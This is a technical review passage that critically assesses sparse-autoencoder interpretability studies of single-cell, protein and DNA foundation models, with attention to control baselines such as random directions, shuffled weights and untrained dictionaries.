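Matching features to labels also requires a control for sequence composition. Coding DNA, promoters and prophages all tend to differ from their surroundings in how often letters and short strings occur, so a feature that only tracks these frequencies could match any of these labels. Ali (2026), in *Causal dictionary learning reveals and validates transcription-factor binding features*, argues that the field has no principled way to tell a real concept from this kind of artefact, and proposes combining SAEs with interventions on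 the model. A simpler first check would be to shuffle a sequence while preserving the frequencies of its short strings. A feature that remains active on the shuffled sequence is probably tracking composition.

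## What the features recover in single-cell models

SAEs on single-cell models readily find features for pathways, cell types and differences between experiments. There is much weaker evidence that any of these features describe gene regulation (which genes control which others).

Because each token is a gene, a feature is usually labelled by its top genes. An SAE on Geneformer gives every feature an activation at each gene in each cell, and the genes are ranked by their average activation over many cells. If genes involved in cell division, such as CDK1 and CDC20, rank highest, the feature gets a label such as "cell cycle".

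The average doesn't show how a feature's response depends on the cell, though. Two features could have the same top genes even if one responds to them only in T cells and the other in every cell. A feature that responds to its genes in every cell may reflect little more than the vector the model assigns to each gene at the input, before the model adds any information about the cell.

### Annotation rates in AIDO.Cell

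*Dissecting and Steering Cell Identity in a Single-Cell Foundation Model*, an ICLR 2026 workshop paper, describes a TopK SAE on layer 12 of AIDO.Cell, another transformer trained on gene expression. About 64% of the SAE's features were significantly enriched for a Gene Ontology term, compared with about 34% of the dimensions of the raw activations.

*SAEs on AIDO.Cell* (2026), a post from a thesis project with the same results, gives more detail. The SAE had 5,120 features, eight times the width of the activation, and its training data was PBMC3K, a small standard set of blood cells. The number of top genes varied from feature to feature. It was set by the participation ratio,

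PR = (Σ sⱼ²)² / Σ sⱼ⁴,

where sⱼ is the feature's average strength on gene j. A feature that is equally active on n genes and silent on the rest has a ratio of exactly n. The median was about 25 genes, but some features had thousands.

This rule adapts to narrow and broad features, but it may disadvantage the raw dimensions. These are rarely zero, so their gene lists are probably much longer, and a long list drawn from many pathways may not be enriched for any of them.

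The post also measures how specific the matches are, since a match to a broad term like "cellular process" would otherwise count as much as a match to "germinal center formation". SAE features matched more specific terms than raw dimensions did, but independent component analysis (ICA), an older method that splits activations into statistically independent parts, did almost exactly as well as the SAE. ICA returns no more components than the activation has dimensions, so matches this specific don't require a dictionary with more features than dimensions.

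The post also reports that 93% of feature pairs share none of their top genes. Two random lists of 25 genes, drawn from 10,000, would have no gene in common about 94% of the time, so this result is weak support for the post's interpretation that the features cover distinct concepts. The features that do overlap are better evidence, because they form groups with related functions, such as viral defence and B-cell signalling.

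### Technical signals and cell types

Some features reflect how the experiment was done instead of the cell's biology. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Features in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, also from an ICLR 2026 workshop, reports both biological and technical signals in scGPT, Geneformer and scFoundation, a model trained on 50 million cells. The three models encode these signals differently, and the paper links these differences to the models' training and architecture.

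Sequencing depth, the number of RNA molecules counted in each cell, is an important technical signal. Zhang, Yang and Li (2026) found in *Do single-cell foundation models need 512 dimensions for one number?* that depth explains about 17% of the variance in scGPT's whole-cell vectors. In small transformers they trained themselves, it explained 54% or 87%, depending on how the training target represented expression.

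Technical features can also look biological. Shallow sequencing detects mostly highly expressed genes, many of which encode parts of the ribosome. A feature that tracks sequencing depth could therefore have ribosomal genes at the top of its gene list and pass an enrichment test for protein synthesis.

According to an earlier preprint of the workshop study, many features capture a cell type in several datasets, but often no single feature represents a given cell type in all of them. A researcher who finds a "macrophage feature" in one dataset therefore can't assume it will detect macrophages in another.

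### Features of whole cells

An SAE can also take a single vector for the whole cell. Its features then have one strength per cell and no direct connection to individual genes. *Can sparse autoencoders make sense of gene expression latent variable models?* (Schuster, 2025) used this approach on multiDGD, a model of gene expression and DNA accessibility, and also applied SAEs to Geneformer. The 2024 preprint reports 5,318 live features for bone marrow, of which about 186 were active in a typical cell. Schuster divided them into "local" features, which are most active in one cell type, and "global" ones. Most of the local features belonged to monocytes or developing red blood cells, and the number of cells of each type did not explain this.

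To connect a whole-cell feature to genes, one can compare expression in the cells where it is active with expression elsewhere. But a feature for an interferon response in T cells would then pick up every gene that distinguishes T cells from other cells. Claye, Marschall and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Interpretable Biological Concepts in Single-cell RNA-seq Foundation Models*, developed a more targeted method:

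1. They took the ten cells in which a feature was most active.
2. For each one, they found the three most similar cells in which the feature was inactive.
3. They replaced the expression of one gene at a time with its value in the similar cell and recorded how much the feature's strength fell.
4. They averaged the falls to rank the genes.

Because the comparison cells are similar, general markers of the cell type largely cancel out. Replacing the highest-ranked genes together reduced the feature's activity more than replacing genes chosen by differential expression. This test somewhat favours the new method because it scores genes by the same kind of replacement used to rank them. The method can also miss redundant genes, because if either of two genes is enough to activate a feature, replacing just one has no effect.

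Claye and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders to scGPT and to scVI, a smaller model that compresses each cell into 50 numbers. An immunologist examined 20 features and 20 neurons from each model without knowing which were which. In both models, the features were easier to interpret than the neurons. They included "cytotoxic lymphocyte", "chemotaxis" and "myocytes" (muscle cells). The myocyte feature is odd in a dataset of immune cells and might reflect stray RNA from the surrounding tissue.

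Nearly half of the features had no interpretation from either the immunologist or an automated pathway test. The study covered only 20 features per model, so a result near 50% has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points. It also used only one expert, so it is unclear whether the labels are reproducible.

The researchers also trained SAEs on a second immune dataset and matched the two dictionaries. The scVI features agreed better than the scGPT ones, but the scGPT comparison was harder because the two datasets shared only 250 input genes. In one matched pair, the features had none of their ten most important genes in common, but the genes came from the same family, a similarity that comparing gene names alone would have missed.

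### The Geneformer and scGPT atlas

Kendiukhov's atlas contains 82,525 features for Geneformer and 24,527 live features for scGPT. Kendiukhov describes it as the first systematic use of SAEs on single-cell foundation models, although Schuster had already applied SAEs to Geneformer in 2024.

The Geneformer SAEs were trained on 2,000 unperturbed cells from K562, a human leukaemia cell line, and the scGPT SAEs on 3,000 immune, kidney and lung cells. Kendiukhov tested each feature's top 20 genes for enrichment against five databases: the Gene Ontology, the pathway collections KEGG and Reactome, the protein interaction database STRING, and TRRUST, which links transcription factors to the genes they control. At a false discovery rate of 5%, 52.4% of the Geneformer features and 31.0% of the scGPT features had at least one significant enrichment.

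The difference does not show that Geneformer learned more biology, since its SAEs also had larger dictionaries, were trained on different cells, and used about 2,000 genes per cell instead of at most 1,200. Annotation rates are also hard to interpret on their own, because Zhang and colleagues found that random directions in scGPT are annotated at least as often as trained features.

Annotations can also mislead. Feature F1116 in the first layer has the label "B cell activation", and its top genes include JAK1, ARL6IP4 and SQSTM1. But K562 cells are not B cells, and JAK1 carries signals in many cell types. The label probably comes from the database's description of a shared signalling pathway. Other labels are more convincing, such as "DNA replication" for a feature whose top genes are RRM1, E2F1, MCM4, MCM6 and RAD51.

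| Geneformer layer | Features with an annotation | Feature–term matches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.6% | 23,959 |
| 4 | 53.9% | 19,910 |
| 8 | 45.4% | 15,679 |
| 11 | 56.2% | 19,943 |
| 15 | 49.0% | 15,571 |
| 16 | 54.7% | 16,080 |
| 17 | 47.0% | 15,764 |

Kendiukhov describes this profile as U-shaped and divides it into four stages: molecular machinery in the early layers, abstract computation in the middle, then broader cellular programmes, and finally prediction. But the rate falls, rises, falls, rises and falls again, and in scGPT it stays between 28.7% and 33.9% throughout. The high rate in the first layers may have a simpler explanation. Activations there are probably still close to the input vectors of individual genes, so features may group genes by identity, as pathway databases do. The low rate in the middle layers shows that features there match the databases less often, which isn't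 enough to conclude that they are abstract.

Few features seem to persist from layer to layer. Only 2–3% closely match a feature in the next layer, and Kendiukhov concludes that Geneformer rebuilds its biological representations at every layer. Differences between SAE training runs could produce the same pattern. When Zhang and colleagues trained two SAEs on the same layer of scGPT, fewer than 5% of the features matched, although their threshold for a match was a cosine similarity of 0.9 rather than Kendiukhov's 0.7. We would need a second SAE for each Geneformer layer to distinguish changes in the model from differences between training runs.

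Kendiukhov also grouped features that tend to be active on the same genes in the same cells. This gave 6 to 12 modules per layer of Geneformer, with themes such as metabolism, translation and immune signalling. In four layers, 95% to 98.5% of the unannotated features share a module with annotated ones, which Kendiukhov acknowledges is almost unavoidable when so few modules cover nearly the whole dictionary. Only 2–3% of the unannotated features formed clusters based on their top genes.

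### The claim of seventy-fold superposition

In the atlas, Kendiukhov also divides the feature count by the number of activation dimensions (82,525 / 1,152 ≈ 72) and concludes that Geneformer packs more than 70 times as many concepts into its activations as they have dimensions. The ratio has the same faults as the count, since it adds up 18 separate layers and depends on the dictionary size. For a single layer it is about 4, which is the dictionary expansion factor Kendiukhov chose before training.

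Each layer's 50 main axes of variation explain 31–38% of the variance, while the SAEs explain 77–85%. This gap does not show that the features are hidden from linear methods in general, because all 1,152 axes would explain 100% of the variance and every SAE feature is a weighted sum of them. It does show that 32 active features can describe an activation better than 50 fixed axes can. That supports the idea that the activations have sparse structure, but it does not establish how many concepts they contain.

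The paper also emphasizes that 98.7% of the matched database terms occur only among features that do not align with any of the 50 main axes. This is expected, because those features make up 99.8% of the total. Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison with random directions, found that none of them aligned with the main axes either, and called the supposed invisibility to those axes "tautological".

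### The knockdown test

The atlas's most important experiment asks whether features reflect regulation. If suppressing a transcription factor changes a feature, and the feature's top genes are known targets of that factor, then the feature may represent part of its regulatory programme. Kendiukhov tested this with CRISPRi data from K562 cells:

1. The test used 100 knockdowns, 48 of transcription factors in TRRUST and 52 of other genes, with 20 cells for each.
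2. Geneformer processed the cells, and the layer-11 SAE converted its activations into feature strengths.
3. A feature counted as responding if its strength differed significantly from 100,000 control positions and the effect was above a minimum size.
4. For each transcription factor, an enrichment test checked whether the responding features' top genes included more of its TRRUST targets than expected by chance.

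Of the 100 knockdowns, 92 changed at least one feature. Only 3 of the 48 transcription factors (6%) changed features that matched their known targets, far below the 30% Kendiukhov had set as a criterion for success.

Geneformer received gene expression measured after the knockdown, so the 92 responses show that its activations reflect the change in its input, not that it could have predicted that change. On average, only 2.5 features responded to each knockdown. Running the same test on random groups of 20 control cells would show how many responses to expect without any knockdown.

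Kendiukhov trained new SAEs on a mixture of K562, immune, kidney and lung cells to test whether K562 cells alone had been too uniform for the SAE to learn regulatory features.

| Cells used to train the SAE | Layer | Transcription factors matched, of 48 |
|---|---|---|
| K562 | 11 | 3 |
| K562 and three tissues | 0 | 0 |
| K562 and three tissues | 5 | 4 |
| K562 and three tissues | 11 | 5 |
| K562 and three tissues | 17 | 1 |

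The rise from three to five matches is not good evidence of improvement. The new SAE matched ATF5, BRCA1, GATA1, RBMX and NFRKB but lost all three original matches, MAX, PHB2 and SRF. If each of these eight changes were equally likely to be a gain or a loss, a split at least as uneven as five to three would occur 73% of the time. All the matches could be false positives, since 48 tests with a 5% false-positive rate would produce 2.4 on average.

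The paper concludes that Geneformer itself is the bottleneck, but the new SAEs differed from the earlier ones only in their training data. They had the same design, dictionary size and number of active features, and Kendiukhov again described each feature by its top 20 genes and compared those with TRRUST. Any of these choices could have hidden regulatory information that Geneformer has.

The test may also miss regulation that the model represents in another form. One transcription factor can control genes in several pathways, so a model that represented its effects well might spread them over many pathway features, none of which would need to have the factor's targets as its top genes. The model could also represent regulation in how features in one layer affect those in the next, which a list of top genes can't show.

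Kendiukhov acknowledges that missing entries in TRRUST make matches harder to find. Suppose a transcription factor has ten recorded targets among 5,000 candidate genes. A random list of 20 genes has a 4% chance of containing at least one target and less than a 0.1% chance of containing two. A result can therefore depend on whether TRRUST includes a single link. Some recorded links may also not operate in K562 cells.

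A useful control would apply the same enrichment test directly to the genes whose expression changed after each knockdown. If these genes also failed to match TRRUST for most transcription factors, the problem would be the database or the small samples, and no model could be expected to pass. If they usually matched, the features' failure would be much stronger evidence that the SAE or Geneformer had lost the information.

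Yanovsky (2026) reports a similar but narrower result in *Dissecting AIDO.Cell*. A test of one transcription factor, TBX21, found no sign that AIDO.Cell represents the direction from the factor to its targets.

### Attention and co-expression

Kendiukhov interprets the atlas's result as evidence that the models learn co-expression, meaning which genes rise and fall together, but not which genes control others. Two genes may be co-expressed because one activates the other, because a third activates both, or because both are active in the same cell type.

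This interpretation builds on an earlier study of attention. In *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, Kendiukhov (2026) treated the attention between two genes in Geneformer as a score for a possible regulatory link, and tested whether these scores predict which genes change expression after a CRISPRi knockdown. Kendiukhov measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a gene that changed ranks above one that did not, where random guessing scores 0.5.

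| How genes are ranked | K562 cells | RPE1 cells (retina) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention to the suppressed gene | 0.704 | 0.747 |
| Correlation with the suppressed gene | 0.703 | 0.658 |
| Variance of the gene's own expression | 0.881 | 0.866 |

The K562 figure for variance comes from 151 knockdowns, and the other two figures in that column come from 280. Variance does best even though it ranks the candidates the same way whichever gene was suppressed. Genes with variable expression are probably more likely to change after any knockdown, and their changes may also be easier to detect. A model combining variance, average expression and the share of cells in which a gene is undetected reached 0.895 in K562 cells. Adding attention or correlation did not improve it.

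These results show that attention adds nothing useful to simple gene statistics for this task, but attention and co-expression may still contain different information. Equal scores in K562 cells could come from different rankings, and attention did clearly better than correlation in RPE1 cells. When a treatment activated genes in K562 cells instead of suppressing them, attention did worse (0.55 against 0.65).

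Another test in the study suggests that the attention signal comes mainly from individual genes' expression. After Kendiukhov controlled for expression level and similar properties, attention lost about 76% of its above-chance ability to recover TRRUST links, while correlation lost only about 9%. Kendiukhov dropped "captures co-expression" from the title of the version published in *BMC Genomics* and replaced it with the narrower claim that attention scores add no value over gene-level features.

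Disabling attention heads, the separate units that compute attention within each layer, gave a similar result. Disabling the 50 heads that best recovered TRRUST links left the K562 score nearly unchanged at 0.701, while disabling 20 random heads lowered it slightly more, to 0.697. So the heads that appear most regulatory are not especially important for predicting the effects of knockdowns.

### How link counts inflate TRRUST scores

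A further problem with using TRRUST to tell true regulatory pairs from false ones is that link counts alone can separate the two. Zhang and colleagues compared 715 pairs of a transcription factor and its target with other pairs whose genes are expressed about as often. They scored each pair by the total number of TRRUST links its two genes have, using no expression data or model, and reached an AUROC of 0.996.

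Each true pair is itself a link, so both of its genes have at least one, and a well-studied transcription factor may have dozens. Genes in the comparison pairs can have few or none. Any score that favours well-studied genes will therefore appear to detect regulation, even if it contains no information about which factor controls which gene.

Attention's ability to predict regulatory links appears to come partly from properties of individual genes. Zhang and colleagues divided attention scores into a part that depends on each gene separately and a part specific to the pair. In the best head, the per-gene part reached an AUROC of 0.80. The pair-specific part, where information about a particular regulatory link should appear, typically scored between 0.51 and 0.53.

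The confound affects the atlas's knockdown test differently because that test checks one transcription factor's targets at a time, so the factor's own link count can't help produce a match. A preference for well-studied target genes could still produce false matches, but it would not explain why 45 of the 48 factors had no match. Missing links could explain some of those failures.

It is still uncertain whether attention contains any regulatory information beyond link counts. Zhang and colleagues got their near-chance result from small transformers they trained themselves. In the attention study, Kendiukhov randomised the TRRUST links while keeping the number of links per gene the same, and the AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.69. Link counts therefore account for most of the above-chance score. The remaining 0.07 could reflect regulation or another property that linked genes share, such as co-expression.

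## Comparison with random directions, untrained models and single neurons

A feature can match an annotation for reasons that have little to do with the SAE, or even with what the model learned. A dictionary with thousands of directions will contain some good matches by chance, and some annotations follow almost directly from the input. To rule out these explanations, researchers repeat the analysis with one component randomised or removed.

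| Control | What it removes | What beating it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The link between activity and annotation | The match is better than chance |
| Untrained or shuffled model | What the model learned | The match depends on the model's training |
| Random or untrained dictionary | What the SAE learned | Training the SAE found better directions than random ones |
| Single neurons | The dictionary | The model's own coordinates do not already match as well |

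A feature that beats one control may still fail another. For instance, a random direction in a well-trained protein model could easily beat a shuffled-label control, even though no SAE was used to find it.

Shuffled labels are the easiest of the four controls to beat. Nearly all the ESM-2 features that Setlur and colleagues tested beat them, including many whose activity could barely be predicted from local shape. The control is stricter if the shuffle preserves whatever might cause a spurious match. When Kendiukhov randomised the TRRUST links but kept the number of links per gene, attention in Geneformer retained most of its above-chance score.

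### A protein model with shuffled weights

Simon and Zou tested whether their matches depend on what ESM-2 learned. They shuffled the values within each of the model's weight matrices and bias vectors, which keeps the architecture and the overall distribution of the weights but destroys any learned pattern. They then trained new SAEs on the shuffled model's activations and scored them the same way. None of the features matched a Swiss-Prot concept, compared with up to 2,548 per layer in the trained model.

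This is the strongest control result in the protein literature, partly because the scoring was so generous. If generous scoring alone could produce matches, the shuffled model should have had some, but it had none, while the real model had thousands. Simon and Zou tried 20 training settings per layer for the real model and six for the shuffled one, but that slight imbalance can't explain so large a gap.

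The SAEs on the shuffled model did have hundreds of features for individual amino acids. Each layer only adds to the amino acid's input vector, so later activations still reveal which amino acid is present even if what the layers add is meaningless. A feature that responds to every glycine is therefore weak evidence that ESM-2 learned anything.

The experiment tests the effect of the model's training. To test the effect of the SAE's training, Simon and Zou would have needed to score random directions in the trained ESM-2, which they did not do. Their neuron baseline, in which up to 14% of a layer's coordinates matched a concept, allows a rough estimate. If random directions matched equally often, a random dictionary of 10,240 features would contain nearly 1,500 matches. The true number might be much lower, because training ESM-2 can give individual coordinates a special role. Still, many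 features could match without a trained SAE. The number of different concepts matched is stronger evidence for the SAE, because the matching coordinates cover only about a tenth as many concepts as the SAE features do.

### An untrained dictionary in RumiFold

In *RumiFold*, Lu, Bau and Jin (2026) compared a trained dictionary with an untrained one. They adapted Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose language model, to predict protein structures and answer questions about protein function. An ESMC encoder supplies a vector for each residue, and Qwen processes these vectors in two folding passes. When Qwen answers a question, it attends to the "folding memory", the information stored for each residue during the second pass.

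They trained TopK SAEs with 16,384 features, 64 of them active at a time, on this memory. They then labeled the features using 100,000 proteins and Swiss-Prot annotations covering 562 concepts for residues and 8,714 for whole proteins. A feature received a label only if it predicted the concept better than an equally large untrained dictionary did on proteins set aside for testing. This rule gave labels to 13.7% of the trained features and 1.1% of the untrained ones.

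The rule already requires a feature to beat an untrained dictionary, which makes the twelvefold difference less impressive. Untrained features can pass only by outperforming other untrained features, so the 1.1% is best read as the rule's false-positive rate. It doesn't measure how many random directions would reach, say, an F1 of 0.5. The 13.7% is more informative because it means that about one feature in seven predicts some annotation better than random directions in the same activations.

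Most of the labelled features detect a protein family or domain and are active on a few residues in each member. About one in a hundred is specific to a kind of residue. One feature detects histidines that bind ubiquinone, a molecule that carries electrons in mitochondria (F1 of 0.96). Another detects a short motif in the enzymes that attach amino acids to transfer RNA (F1 of 0.71). These scores are probably too low, because a missing Swiss-Prot annotation counts as an error.

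Lu and colleagues also counted the concepts that have their own feature, and compared the folding memory with the ESMC vectors that Qwen receives.

| SAE trained on | Features with a label | Domain, repeat and motif concepts (of 179) | Binding-site concepts (of 141) | Active-site concepts (of 69) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESMC vectors | 21.3% | 37 | 17 | 7 |
| Folding memory, before training on Gene Ontology terms | 13.6% | 50 | 32 | 13 |
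| Folding memory, after that training | 13.7% | 64 | 35 | 19 |
| Folding memory, untrained dictionary | 1.1% | not reported | not reported | not reported |

The ESMC dictionary has the largest share of labelled features but covers the fewest concepts, 61 against 118 for the final model, because so many of its features detect families. The share of labelled features therefore does not reliably indicate how much biology a dictionary covers, but it is the only measure reported for the untrained dictionary.

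### Random directions in single-cell models

The same control gives a very different result in single-cell models. Zhang and colleagues trained SAEs with 1,024 features, 32 active at a time, on two layers of scGPT and two layers of a six-layer transformer they had trained themselves. For comparison, they drew 1,024 random directions, projected the activations onto each one, and set negative values to zero. They tested the top genes of every feature and random direction for enrichment in Gene Ontology and Reactome terms.

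| Model and layer | SAE features with a match | Random directions with a match |
|---|---|---|
| scGPT, layer 6 | 40.4% | 43.3% |
| scGPT, layer 12 | 35.1% | 50.5% |
| Zhang and colleagues' transformer, layer 3 | 9.0% | 39.1% |
| Zhang and colleagues' transformer, layer 6 | 12.6% | 39.8% |

The difference in layer 6 of scGPT is small enough to be sampling error, but the random directions clearly did better in the other three cases. Principal components of scGPT's activations, which can also be computed without an SAE, reached 44.1%.

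These results undermine the use of annotation rates as evidence that an SAE has isolated biological concepts. In Kendiukhov's atlas, 31.0% of the scGPT features had an annotation, lower than either rate for random directions here. The two studies used different databases and probably different gene lists, so their rates are not directly comparable, but the atlas's rate needs its own baseline.

The experiment includes no SAE on Geneformer, so it applies to the larger half of the atlas only by analogy. Zhang and colleagues used dictionaries half the size of Kendiukhov's for scGPT, and they trained each of their scGPT dictionaries on only about 8 million activations (2,000 steps of 4,096), compared with a billion for the Evo 2 SAE. Longer training might have produced better features. They also don't report how many top genes they used for each feature, and that number strongly affects an enrichment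 test.

An annotation rate also gives every match equal weight, so a trained feature whose top genes nearly all belong to one pathway counts the same as a random direction with a few such genes among its top 20. Some SAE features could therefore be much better than any random direction even though the overall rates are similar. The study shows that the rate cannot be used to tell good dictionaries from random ones, but it does not show that the features are meaningless.

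Features that appear to represent cell types need a similar control. Zhang and colleagues predicted cell type from their own transformers' whole-cell vectors, with an F1 of about 0.65 averaged over cell types. A principal component analysis of which genes were detected in each cell reached 0.73 without a neural network. Untrained transformers scored 0.44, about the same as a random projection of the same detection data. scGPT did better than the detection data on five datasets (0.81 against 0.67), so its vectors do contain additional information about cell type. But a feature that is active only in B cells might still reflect little more than which genes were detected.

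### Why the results differ

Random directions do well partly because they are applied to the activations of a trained model. If scGPT gives related genes similar activations, the genes furthest along any direction will tend to be related too. This probably explains why random directions match anything at all, but it can't explain the contrast with RumiFold, where the untrained dictionary was also applied to a trained model's activations. The explanation is also largely untested. Zhang and colleagues list untrained layers among their comparisons, but their tables give enrichment rates only for trained models.

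A second possible reason is that a gene's annotations depend only on which gene it is. CDK1 belongs to the cell-cycle gene sets in every cell, so a direction that separates genes by identity can match a pathway without using the rest of the cell. But a cysteine's labels, apart from its amino-acid type, depend on the rest of the protein. The shuffled ESM-2 result fits this explanation, since its features matched only amino-acid types.

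There is less direct support for this in single-cell models. Zhang and colleagues tested how well the similarity of two genes' input vectors in scGPT predicts whether they share a Gene Ontology process. The AUROC was 0.595 (chance is 0.5). A simple factorisation of which genes are detected in the same cells did about as well, at 0.602. Gene identity therefore carries some information about pathways, but it is unclear whether this is enough to explain an annotation rate above 40%.

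The enrichment test is probably a third reason. Well-studied genes have many annotations, so they are more likely to share one. In the same test of gene pairs, adding up the two genes' annotation counts gave an AUROC of 0.914. If a random direction ranks well-studied genes highly, it may be enriched for some annotation even if it represents nothing in particular. RumiFold's rule is much stricter because a feature has to predict its label on new proteins and do so better than an untrained dictionary.

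Sparsity may also put the SAE features at a disadvantage. Only 32 of the 1,024 features are active on each token, so a typical feature is on for about 3% of tokens. A random direction is on for roughly half of them, because Zhang and colleagues centred the activations first. The random direction's gene ranking may therefore rest on far more data and be less noisy. Any dead features left in the count would lower the SAE's rate further, though neither effect has been tested directly.

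Applying RumiFold's rule to scGPT would help separate these explanations. A feature would get a pathway label only if it predicted which genes not used in the labelling belong to the pathway, and did so better than the best of an equal number of random directions. If trained features passed much more often than random ones, the lenient test would be the main problem. Otherwise, the more likely problem would be the SAEs or labels that depend only on gene identity.

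### The same controls in language models

Heap and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, trained SAEs on language models with random weights and found that automated interpretability scores were similar to those for trained models. The result for the shuffled ESM-2 was different because the two studies used different standards of success. A language model has tens of thousands of tokens, and a feature that responds to one word or a few related ones is easy to describe, so it can score well. An SAE can find such features in a random transformer for the same reason that it finds amino-acid features in a shuffled ESM-2, but a single amino acid doesn't count as a Swiss-Prot concept.

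This suggests that the more a token's identity reveals about its label, the less a match with that label depends on what the model learned. If so, single-cell models, which have a separate token for each of thousands of genes, would resemble language models more than protein models in this respect. Matches in DNA models should depend even more on learning than those in protein models, because DNA has only four letters. This rule fits the results so far, but no study has tested it by applying the same controls to all these kinds of model.

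Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested the SAE's own training more thoroughly. They trained SAEs on the language models Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, but kept part of each SAE random:

- With a frozen decoder, the feature directions stay at their random starting values, and only the rest of the SAE learns.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move, but its cosine with its starting value must stay at or above 0.8.
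- With a frozen encoder, the inputs that activate each feature are largely fixed at random, and the SAE learns only the thresholds and the decoder.

The paper's main claim is that these baselines match fully trained SAEs. The soft-frozen decoder nearly does. It explained 79% of the variance in the activations, compared with 85% for full training, and its average interpretability score was 0.87, compared with 0.90. It also did about as well as full training at isolating a concept in a single feature and at changing specific facts in the model's output.

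But a soft-frozen direction is far from random, because the constraint leaves it a lot of room to learn. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a cosine of up to 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that start. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.02 with any given concept. The fully frozen versions are a cleaner control, and they did worse, explaining only 58% to 60% of the variance. The frozen decoder scored 0.57 to 0.62 on editing facts, against 0.72 to 0.74 for full training. With the frozen encoder, only about 30% of features had an interpretability score above 0.7.

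Freezing the decoder or encoder hardly changed one measure, the accuracy of the single best feature for detecting a concept such as sentiment or profession. Accuracy was 0.70 with full training, 0.70 with a frozen decoder and 0.65 with a frozen encoder. Korznikov and colleagues point out that a dictionary with tens of thousands of features will contain some that correlate with a concept by chance. The same concern applies to any biological study that reports the best feature for each annotation.

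They also tested SAEs on artificial activations built from known directions. Each activation had 100 dimensions and combined about 20 of 3,200 directions, and the SAEs had the right number of features and the right sparsity. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real data, all the designs explained about 71% of the variance. But BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, and TopK recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered directions were among the most common. This test is hard because 20 active directions in 100 dimensions is far more crowded than 64 in the 4,096 dimensions of Evo 2. Still, it shows that an SAE can reconstruct activations well and miss most of the rarer concepts, which are often the interesting ones in biology.

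If a trained SAE and a partly random one get the same score, either they are equally good or the score doesn't capture the difference. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) found that the second explanation is often plausible. The study audited SAEBench, the standard set of tests for SAEs on language models, using 35 SAEs trained on artificial data with known directions, plus a perfect SAE built from those directions. One benchmark, which measures how well removing features corrects a biased classifier, ranked the perfect SAE below 11 of the 35 trained ones. That benchmark and a related one also gave some SAEs lower scores the longer they trained.

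Testing whether a few features could detect a concept worked better. Scores rose with the SAEs' true quality, but with 16 features nearly every SAE exceeded 99% accuracy on single concepts, so the test couldn't separate good SAEs from mediocre ones. The most reliable version used 113 datasets instead of five. Biology has an advantage here because Swiss-Prot provides hundreds of concepts for such a test. Chanin also found that when SAEs differed only slightly in design, the top scorer on many benchmarks changed with each retraining. Small score differences between designs therefore mean little unless they hold up over several training runs, and this presumably applies to protein SAEs too.

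### Stability across training runs

If an SAE finds the model's own concepts, a second SAE trained from a different random start should find most of them again. For language models, Chanin cites a study by Paulo and Belrose in which about 30% of features recurred. In single-cell models, Zhang and colleagues found that 4.6% recurred in layer 6 of scGPT, 2.8% in layer 12, and 0.1% in their own transformer.

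Those figures depend on a strict threshold for a match, a cosine above 0.9 between decoder directions. Two features for the same pathway could easily have a cosine of 0.7 and count as different. Training was also short, so many features may not have converged. But chance would produce essentially no matches, because a cosine of 0.9 between random directions in scGPT's 512 dimensions is about 20 standard deviations above the mean. The 47 or so features that recurred in layer 6 therefore reflect real regularities in the activations, though they are a small part of the dictionary.

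Jedryszek and Crook used three SAEs trained from different starting points to study which kinds of feature recur in Boltz-1. For 35 concepts in each of 21 layers, they picked the feature that best detected the concept and checked whether both other SAEs had a close counterpart.

| Kind of concept | Average F1 of the best feature | Features that recurred |
|---|---|---|
| Amino acids | 0.84 | 56% |
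| Secondary structure (helices, strands and coils) | 0.67 | 16% |
| Functional annotations in Swiss-Prot | 0.21 | 15% |

Features that detected their concept better were also more stable (overall rank correlation 0.51). This mostly reflects the difference between amino acids and other concepts, since the correlation within each kind of concept was only 0.09 to 0.19. The most stable features are also the kind that SAEs find in a shuffled ESM-2, so keeping only stable features would tend to select those that reveal least about what the model learned.

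Some unstable features are clearly useful. The feature for the histidine in the His-Arg-Asp motif of kinases was active in 9 of the 23 such motifs in the data and, in the proteins that contain one, on no other residue. Neither this feature nor the four features for zinc binding had a close counterpart in the other SAEs. Jedryszek and Crook checked whether the other SAEs had spread the same information over a group of features and found no sign of this, though five features are too few to settle the question.

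Rarity may explain the instability. Reconstructing a motif that occurs 23 times in nearly 200,000 residues barely reduces an SAE's overall error, so whether the SAE learns a feature for the motif may depend on its random initialization. In the tests with artificial data, SAEs also recovered mainly the most common directions. If rarity is the cause, an unstable feature can still be a good detector, but the absence of a feature is poor evidence that the model lacks the concept. These SAEs were also barely sparse, with 256 active features for 384 dimensions, which leaves many equally good ways to describe the same activation.

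For biology, it may be more useful to check whether different SAEs find the same concepts than whether they find the same directions. Two SAEs could each have a good zinc feature with quite different directions, and comparing directions would miss the agreement. Researchers can instead use annotations to count how many concepts both SAEs detect on held-out proteins. SAEs on several protein models have found zinc features, which suggests that SAEs may agree considerably more on concepts than on directions.

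### The renewed case for neurons

The usual argument for SAEs begins with the claim that single neurons mix unrelated concepts, but two posts challenged this for language models. In "Neural Networks Are Already Clean" (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued that most neurons are understandable on their own. He estimated that about 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main function, if positive and negative activations count separately. In "Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1" (November 2026), Anthropic reported that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

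Even if both claims are right, a dictionary could still be useful, because a neuron can have one main function while the concept a researcher cares about is spread over many neurons. A neuron could also contribute only one concept on each input but several across many inputs. Still, the claims weaken the assumption that single neurons can't be usefully interpreted, which many biological studies take from the language-model literature without testing it thoroughly.

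The existing comparisons in biology can't settle this. Simon and Zou tested coordinates of the residual stream instead of feed-forward neurons, and their scoring missed the strongly negative values that Cammarata counts separately. The AIDO.Cell comparison also used raw dimensions, and its method of choosing top genes may have disadvantaged those dimensions.

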